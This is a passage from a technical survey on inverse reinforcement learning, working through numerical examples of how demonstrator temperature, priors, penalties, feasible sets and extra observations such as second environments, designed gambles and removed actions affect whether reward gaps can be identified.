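The estimate also depends on whether the algorithm reports the posterior mean or mode. The half-normal prior is equivalent to the quadratic penalty with c = 1, so the mode at λ = 0.1 is 1.57, compared with a mean of 1.86. At λ = 0.001, still with no errors in a million visits, the mode is 0.02 and the mean is 0.81. As λ goes to zero, the posterior approaches the prior, which has mode 0 and mean 0.80. A user who reports the mode at small λ would therefore conclude that the actions nearly tie.

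*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes the same effect in an example where the demonstrator chooses between final states worth 1 and −1. Each reward update has a data term, which compares the demonstrator's choice with the choices the current reward predicts, and a prior term, which pulls the reward towards its prior mean. At low temperature, the data term vanishes once the reward ranks the two states correctly, leaving only the prior term.

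*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) reports an apparently opposite problem, in which likelihood ratios become so extreme when the assumed β is large that the prior has almost no influence. Both effects occur because the data overwhelm the prior on which action is better but barely change it on how much better. After ten identical choices at λ = 0.1, the likelihood favours a gap of 1 over a gap of −1 by about 10⁴³ to 1, but a gap of 5 over a gap of 2 by only 1.00000002 to 1.

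The paper's remedy is to raise the likelihood ratio to the power 1/T. In the single-gap example, a fixed T has the same effect as dividing the number of visits by T. With a million visits and T = 1,000, the posterior would start to follow the prior at a gap of about 0.69 instead of 1.38.

Penalised fits raise the same issues, because the penalty acts as a prior and the fitted reward is the posterior mode. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Choi and Kim suggested that both maximum-margin and maximum-entropy methods can be given this Bayesian interpretation.

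### The linear programme of Ng and Russell

Ng and Russell's method starts from the feasible set of a deterministic policy. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) restates it as a linear programme for rewards that depend only on the state. The programme maximises the sum of the smallest gaps in each state, minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute rewards. It considers only rewards that make the observed policy optimal and do not exceed a fixed size.

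We can adapt this to a single state by giving each action its own reward between −1 and 1. For the best action, b and c, the programme maximises

min(R* − R_b, R* − R_c) − c(|R*| + |R_b| + |R_c|),

where R* is the reward of the best action and the multiplier c is the size of the penalty. Raising R* by 1 increases the smallest gap by 1 and costs c. Lowering both other rewards by 1 also increases it by 1, but costs 2c. The solution therefore takes one of three values, apart from ties at the two thresholds:

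- If c is below 1/2, the rewards are 1, −1 and −1, and both gaps are 2.
- If c is between 1/2 and 1, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and both gaps are 1.
- If c is above 1, all the rewards are zero.

A small change in the penalty can double the gaps or remove them, so the programme is worth solving for a range of penalties. Temperature has no effect as long as the demonstrator's most common action is the best one, because the programme uses only the policy's best actions, not the frequency of each mistake.

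Komanduru and Honorio propose minimising the sum of absolute rewards while requiring every gap to be at least 1. In the three-action example, this also gives rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The margin of 1 sets the scale of the rewards, and *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that such a constant is arbitrary because it can be rescaled together with the reward.

They compared the two methods on 30 random problems with five states and five actions and another 30 with seven of each, estimating the transition probabilities from samples. Once the sample reached the size their theorem requires, their method found a reward that made the intended policy optimal in almost every trial. The original programme did so far less often, probably because it allows gaps of zero, so a small error in the transition probabilities can make the wrong action better. They tested only whether the policy was optimal, so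 the results don't show how close either method came to the true gaps.

### The feasible set and its average

An algorithm can return the whole feasible set instead of choosing one reward. In the example with rewards between −1 and 1, it would report that the gaps of b and c each lie between 0 and 2. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses feasible sets to learn from suboptimal demonstrators. It also analyses a maximum-entropy baseline that assigns each demonstrator an inverse temperature before fitting the reward. Doubling all the inverse temperatures would halve every fitted gap, so the assigned values determine the scale of the fitted reward.

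However, an agent needs a policy to act in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli propose the policy with the smallest average loss over a bounded part of the feasible set. Because a policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, this policy is optimal for the average of the reward functions in that part, which they call the reward centroid.

The average depends on how we bound the set. Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others before the observer has any data. Independent normal priors with mean zero and equal variance have the same problem. In the two-state example, the policy that stays in both states is optimal with probability 0.02, while each of the other three is optimal with probability at least 0.30. If the demonstrator never leaves A, this prior gives a probability of 0.93 that it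 would return from B, although the data include no visits to B.

Lazzati and Metelli therefore put fixed limits on the optimal values and the gaps instead of on the rewards, which gives every deterministic policy the same weight. In a single state with an optimal demonstrator, each unseen gap is uniformly distributed between 0 and some limit C, so it averages C/2. The value part averages zero, so the centroid is 0 for the best action and −C/2 for each of the others. With three actions, this becomes 1, 0 and 0 after shifting and rescaling.

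They derive centroids for all three kinds of demonstrator, assuming for the two noisy ones that the demonstrator reaches every state:

| Demonstrator | Centroid, up to shifting and positive scaling |
|---|---|
| Optimal, with a deterministic policy | 1 for the action taken, 0 for the others |
| Maximum-causal-entropy | log π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log(π(a\|s) / max_b π(b\|s)) |

The Boltzmann-rational centroid is −g(s,a)/λ. At every positive temperature, its rescaled values are 1, 0.5 and 0 for the best action, action b and action c, respectively. At zero temperature, they jump to 1, 0 and 0.

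With finite data, their algorithms replace any estimated probability below a threshold with the threshold, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. According to their theorems, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the inverse of this threshold. But combining the lemmas in the proof gives the inverse square, which is a million times larger at the threshold of 10⁻⁶ used in their simulations. The stated dependence is still plausible, because sampling error is smaller for rarer actions and the lemmas do not use this fact.

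The simulations use 10 × 10 grids with five actions, and the demonstrator's policy is known exactly in every state the demonstrator visits. The new environment reverses the arrows, and in some runs the discount factor also changes, for example from 0.7 to 0.95. In the main examples, the centroid policies resemble the policy that best matches how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. A policy based on a random member of the feasible set bears little relation to the demonstrator's behaviour.

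The two noisy centroids give every action in an unvisited state a reward of log 10⁻⁶, or about −14, which comes entirely from the threshold. The agent therefore tries to return to states that the demonstrator visited. For an optimal demonstrator, the algorithm instead gives actions in unvisited states a reward of 1/5, which is higher than the reward for a known mistake.

### How the answers change as the demonstrator cools

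We now apply these rules to the same records, assuming the demonstrator makes a million choices and rounding the expected number of each error to a whole number. At λ = 0.1, the record contains b about 6,700 times and c 45 times. At λ = 0.05, it contains b 45 times and c never, and at λ = 0.02 it contains neither. The table shows the ratio of b's inferred gap to c's. The true ratio is 0.50.

| Rule | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.02 |
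|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, no penalty | 0.50 | tends to 0 | tends to 1 |
| Maximum likelihood, quadratic penalty with c = 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Posterior means, half-normal priors | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational centroid, threshold 10⁻⁶ | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Linear programme with c below 1, or optimal-demonstrator centroid | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unpenalised maximum likelihood estimates change most abruptly as λ falls. When only c is missing from the data, its estimated gap grows without limit while b's stays near 0.5, so b looks almost as good as the best action by comparison. Once b is missing too, the two gaps grow together. The penalty, the prior and the threshold make the change more gradual, but their estimates differ at λ = 0.05, where the data determine only one of the gaps. At λ = 0.02, every rule rates b and c as equally bad because the data don't distinguish them.

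Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that an inferred reward is right. A better check is to simulate demonstrators with the same optimal policy but very different gaps, then run the algorithm on simulated records as long as the real one. If it returns the same reward for a gap of 1.9 as for a gap of 190, the data did not determine the size of the gap.

Experiments of this kind should vary the temperature and measure the error in the gaps. Neither Komanduru and Honorio's experiments nor Lazzati and Metelli's do so. Ghosal and colleagues varied β, but they used a fixed list of candidate rewards, which ruled out unbounded estimates.

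## Further observations that recover the gaps

When a record does not determine a gap, the observer has to collect different data by changing the environment, the available actions, the demonstrator or the temperature. Some of these changes reveal the sizes of gaps even when the demonstrator never errs, while others help only if it makes mistakes.

### A second environment or discount factor

Suppose two maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators have the same reward and temperature but different discount factors or transitions. The first has policy π, discount factor γ, transitions T and soft values v. The second has π′, γ′, T′ and soft values u. Each policy gives an expression for the same reward, and setting the two expressions equal gives

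v(s) − γE_T[v(s′)] − u(s) + γ′E_T′[u(s′)] = λ log π′(a|s) − λ log π(a|s).

The observer knows the right-hand side. With n states and k actions, this is a system of nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. It never has a unique solution, because adding a constant c to v and (1 − γ)c/(1 − γ′) to u leaves the left-hand side unchanged. If no other kind of change does this, the system determines v up to a constant. By Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues, the two policies then identify the reward up to a constant, so this constant is the only ambiguity left from shaping. For Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, the same derivation works with g(s,a) − g′(s,a) on the right-hand side, where g′ is the gap in the second environment.

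In the two-state example, as long as staying in A and returning from B are best, the gaps are

- g_A = (1 + γ)R(A, stay) − R(A, go) − γR(B, return)
- g_B = γR(A, stay) + (1 − γ)R(B, return) − R(B, stay).

Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces each gap by 0.1 times the difference between R(A, stay) and R(B, return). The gaps fall from 1.9 and 0.4 to 1.8 and 0.3, so this difference is 1. The formulas then give the other two rewards, so the observer recovers the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0.5 up to a constant.

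A known deadline can replace the second discount factor, because the demonstrator looks ahead fewer steps as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the demonstrator up to the deadline identifies, up to a constant, a reward that does not change over time, if the demonstrator's actions lead to sufficiently varied paths and the observer knows the reward at the deadline. In the two-state example, two steps are enough. With one step left, the gap of "go" in A is the difference in immediate reward, 1. With two steps left, it is 1.45, and the extra 0.45 reflects how much better it is to be in A than in B for the last step.

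### What low temperature does to the linear system

The example divides a difference between two gaps by 0.1, so it multiplies any error in that difference by 10. Cao and colleagues note in Remark 4 that the stability of their result depends on the singular values of the linear system, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in the unknowns in different directions. The smallest singular value is always zero because of the constants, so the system is well-conditioned if the ratio of the largest to the second smallest is not too large. In the two-state example, this ratio is 5.8 when the second discount factor is 0.4, 34 when it is 0.8 and 360 when it is 0.89.

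These ratios do not depend on the temperature, which affects only the right-hand side. Even if the system is well-conditioned, an error in λ log π carries over to the solution. If an action never appears, its equation has no finite right-hand side.

The observer can drop that equation and solve the others. At λ = 0.1, a million visits to each state under each discount factor contain many errors in B but probably none in A. From the errors in B alone, the observer can estimate that R(A, stay) exceeds R(B, return) by 1, with a standard error of 0.009. If we set R(A, stay) to 1, the observer also learns that R(B, stay) is 0.5, but only that R(A, go) is at most about 0.53. The second discount factor lets the observer recover the value part of the reward, but not the gap that was too large to measure.

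At λ = 0.01, neither record is likely to contain an error in either state. The observer then learns only inequalities, as with two optimal demonstrators, and the possible rewards still fill a four-dimensional region.

A second environment can reveal the missing gap if it makes the gap smaller. If both actions in A led back to A, the gap of "go" would be 1 instead of 1.9. At λ = 0.1, the observer would then have a 95% chance of seeing an error within 66,000 visits, instead of about 530 million.

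### More than two demonstrators

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition of Cao and colleagues into a rank test that is easy to compute. Two maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of the linear system has rank 2n − 1. For three demonstrators, the required rank is 3n − 1. The condition held in all 100 of their random problems with 18 states and five actions. It depends only on the transitions and discount factors, so it can hold even at temperatures so low that no realistic record would contain the necessary errors.

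Some ambiguity remains no matter how many demonstrators are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that the demonstrator's actions do not affect. A bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to the expected total reward of every policy, so it cannot be inferred from behaviour.

This ambiguity does not change which policies are optimal if the variable remains exogenous. In a 400-state grid with randomly changing wind, four demonstrators with different wind distributions were enough to find an optimal policy for other wind distributions, although they did not identify the reward. Restricting the form of the reward can also help identify it. In a model of a firm's investment, two demonstrators were not enough to identify a general reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three accounting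 quantities, the same two demonstrators identified it exactly.

### Optimal demonstrators in environments of the observer's choice

An observer who can design the environment can learn the relative sizes of the reward gaps even from a demonstrator who makes no errors. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how to do this when the reward depends only on the state. The observer offers gambles to an optimal demonstrator and uses its choices to recover the reward up to scale and shift.

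Suppose the demonstrator receives 1 per step in A, 0.5 in B and 0 in a third state, C. The observer offers it a single choice in B. It can stay there for good, or accept a gamble that sends it to A for good with probability q and to C for good otherwise. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 5 and the gamble is worth 10q, so the demonstrator switches from staying to gambling at q = 0.5. In general, the switching point is

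(R(B) − R(C)) / (R(A) − R(C)).

If the reward in B were 0.8, the switch would come at q = 0.8. Each choice shows whether the switching point is above or below the current q, so ten choices are enough to locate it to within 0.001. The method works without noise because the observer supplies the probabilities. The switching point gives an equation between rewards because the two options are equally good there, whereas an ordinary demonstration shows only that one option is better than another.

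The full procedure first finds the best and worst states by having the demonstrator choose between pairs of states. It then offers a gamble between the best and worst states in all the remaining states at once. The number of experiments grows as log(d/ε) for d states and accuracy ε. With 100 states, about 24 experiments determine every reward to within 0.001 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1.

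When the true reward is constant, the demonstrator is indifferent and could by chance make the same choices as a demonstrator with any other reward, so Amin and Singh's definition of success allows any answer.

Few observers can choose transitions so freely, and Amin and Singh also study an observer who must choose from a limited set of environments. In a maze, for example, the observer can vary distances by moving walls. If the demonstrator goes to a location y 4 steps away instead of a location x 11 steps away, and γ = 0.8, then the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 times the reward at x. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who always picks the environment guaranteed to shrink the set of possible rewards the most needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

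Varying the environment is necessary even if the demonstrator wants to help. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that cooperative methods, in which a person acts alongside the learner to resolve its uncertainty, still leave the reward unidentified if they use a single environment.

The same idea applies when rewards depend on actions. In the two-state example, an optimal demonstrator in B returns to A when the discount factor γ is above 0.5 and stays in B when it is below. At γ = 0.5 the gap in B is zero, so R(B, stay) must be the average of R(A, stay) and R(B, return). An observer could vary the discount factor by changing the chance that the task ends after each step.

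Low temperature makes this method more reliable. In the gamble example, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator at λ = 0.1 chooses the worse option more than 1% of the time only if q is within 0.046 of the switching point. At λ = 0.01, that distance shrinks to 0.0046. An observer who knows λ can also infer the scale of the reward from the error rates near the switching point. The most informative gambles for this have a gap of about 2.4λ, so at λ = 0.1 the observer should offer q near 0.524 or 0.476.

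### Removing the best action

Removing an optimal demonstrator's best action reveals the second-best one. In the one-state example with gaps of 0.5 for b and 1 for c, the demonstrator would switch to b. It would do the same if c's gap were 100, so the observer learns the order of the actions but not the sizes of the gaps.

In a sequential problem, removing an action can also show how gaps in different states compare. If "stay" is removed from A, an optimal demonstrator in the two-state example stays in B, which shows that g_A is at least 2.11 times g_B. This rules out many rewards, but the rest still fill a four-dimensional region.

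A noisy demonstrator reveals much more. With "stay" removed from A, staying in B for good is worth 5 and returning to A is worth 4.05, so returning now has a gap of 0.95. In terms of the original gaps,

0.95 = 0.9 g_A − 1.9 g_B.

An observer who knows that g_B is 0.4 can solve this for g_A and obtain 1.9. At λ = 0.1, the demonstrator returns to A by mistake about once in 13,000 visits to B. A million visits to B determine g_A with a standard error of 0.013, whereas a million visits to A in the original environment would probably show only that g_A exceeds 1.27.

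Removing the best action also helps in the one-state example. At λ = 0.1, the observer needs about 66,000 visits for a 95% chance of seeing c while all three actions are available. Without the best action, the demonstrator chooses between b and c, whose values differ by only 0.5, and 450 visits are enough. Another 450 visits with all three actions available give the same chance of seeing b. The observer then adds the two measured differences to get c's gap. At λ = 0.05, this method reduces the visits needed from 1.5 billion to about 130,000.

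The calculation for c requires an action of intermediate value. It also relies on the Boltzmann rule, under which the odds between two actions do not depend on which other actions are available. People do not always choose this way.

### Demonstrators with a known loss

A cold demonstrator's record puts lower limits on the gaps of unseen actions. A worse demonstrator can supply upper limits if the observer knows the most reward it could be losing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* combines an optimal demonstrator with worse ones whose losses have known limits. Each action adds to a worse demonstrator's loss its gap times the discounted number of times the demonstrator takes it, and the total can't exceed the known limit.

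Suppose a worse demonstrator stays in whichever state it starts in, and the observer knows that this loses a total of at most 5 from either state. Starting from B, it loses g_B at every step, or 10g_B in total, so g_B cannot exceed 0.5. If an optimal demonstrator always returns from B, the observer now knows that g_B lies between 0 and 0.5. g_A still has no such limit, because neither demonstrator leaves A.

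If the worse demonstrator stayed in B on only 1% of visits, a maximum loss of 5 would allow a gap of 495. That limit doesn't help when bounded rewards already limit gaps to 10. The method needs no model of the demonstrators' errors, but someone must measure or bound their losses in units of reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces the assumption of optimality with a declared limit on each demonstrator's loss. It keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss is within its limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The paper proves that even demonstrators who are all far from optimal can rule out every reward under which the truly optimal policy would have a large loss. To do so, they must together cover enough of the environment, and their declared limits must be close to their actual losses.

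This guarantee covers which policy is optimal, not the sizes of the gaps. A constant reward always satisfies the limits, so the paper selects a reward under which the demonstrators outperform a policy known to be poor by as much as possible. Knowing that one demonstrator beats another by at least some positive amount would rule out constant rewards directly.

The paper tests the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, some of which are useful shortcuts. In one test, each demonstrator knows about a single portal. As the number of demonstrators rises from 1 to 20, the loss of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward falls from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-causal-entropy baseline that assumes β = 1 for every demonstrator, the loss falls only from 0.564 to 0.550.

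The paper proves that any choice of fixed temperatures can fail, using one good demonstrator and several bad ones who always take the worse of two actions. If β is 1 for all of them, two bad demonstrators are enough to make the worse action look better by 0.5. If β is 10 for the good one and 0.1 for the bad ones, the same construction needs 204 bad demonstrators. Estimating the temperatures might not solve the problem. With two or more bad demonstrators, the likelihood can still favour the explanation that the bad ones are careful and the good one is choosing at random. The declared losses resolve this by identifying the good demonstrator, information that the baseline uses only to set temperatures.

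### The same demonstrator at several temperatures

An observer may be able to make a careful demonstrator less careful, for instance by giving it less time. At λ = 1, estimating the gap of 1.9 in A with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 880 visits. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows both temperatures, the observer can estimate the small gaps from the colder record and the large gaps from the hotter one.

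The observer may not know how much time pressure raises the temperature, but can estimate it from an action that appears in both records. Suppose the observer knows that the original temperature is 0.1 and has measured g_B as 0.4. Under time pressure, the log-odds of staying in B change from −4 to −0.4, so the new temperature is 1. With 100,000 visits to each state at the higher temperature, the observer can estimate g_A with a standard error of about 0.03. With only 1,000 visits to each, the new temperature is uncertain by 16% and the standard error of g_A is about 0.3.

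This calculation assumes that time pressure changes the temperature by the same factor in every state and leaves the reward, the environment and the demonstrator's planning unchanged. Part of this assumption is testable, because if only the temperature has changed, the log-odds of every action must change by the same factor. A demonstrator that responded to time pressure by considering only the next reward would fail this test, because it would prefer staying in B to returning. A milder response, such as planning with a discount factor of 0.8, would change the ratio of the gaps from 4.75 to 6, which is harder to detect.

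Lapses may also become more common under time pressure, although a given lapse rate distorts the estimated gaps less at a higher temperature. Changing the temperature never resolves the ambiguity caused by reward shaping. If the demonstrator stays exactly optimal under time pressure, the second record provides no further information about the gaps.

### Costs and assumptions

| Additional data | What an optimal demonstrator adds | What a cold Boltzmann-rational demonstrator adds | What the observer needs |
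|---|---|---|---|
| A second environment or discount factor | More inequalities between rewards | The value part, if enough errors are visible, and any gap that becomes small enough to measure | The same reward in both cases, and sufficiently different environments |
| Environments designed by the observer | State rewards up to scale and shift | The scale as well, if λ is known | Control over where actions lead |
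| Behaviour without the best action | The next best action | Large gaps, measured through smaller ones | Control over which actions are available |
| Worse demonstrators | Upper limits on some gaps | Upper limits to go with the lower limits from its own record | A reliable limit on each demonstrator's loss |
| A higher temperature | Nothing, unless it starts to make errors | Gaps that were too large to measure | A change that affects only the temperature |

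Further observations can greatly reduce the number of visits needed to measure a single large gap. At λ = 0.1, an observer who waits for an error needs about 530 million visits to A to measure the gap there to within about 0.1. Removing "stay" from A reduces this to about 40,000 visits to B. Raising the temperature to 1 reduces it to about 880 visits to A, plus roughly 10,000 visits to B if the observer has to estimate the new temperature.

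Of these options, only designed environments recover the relative sizes of rewards when the demonstrator never errs and its losses are unknown. Even then, setting the unit of reward requires a known temperature, a known loss or a reward that the observer can measure directly.
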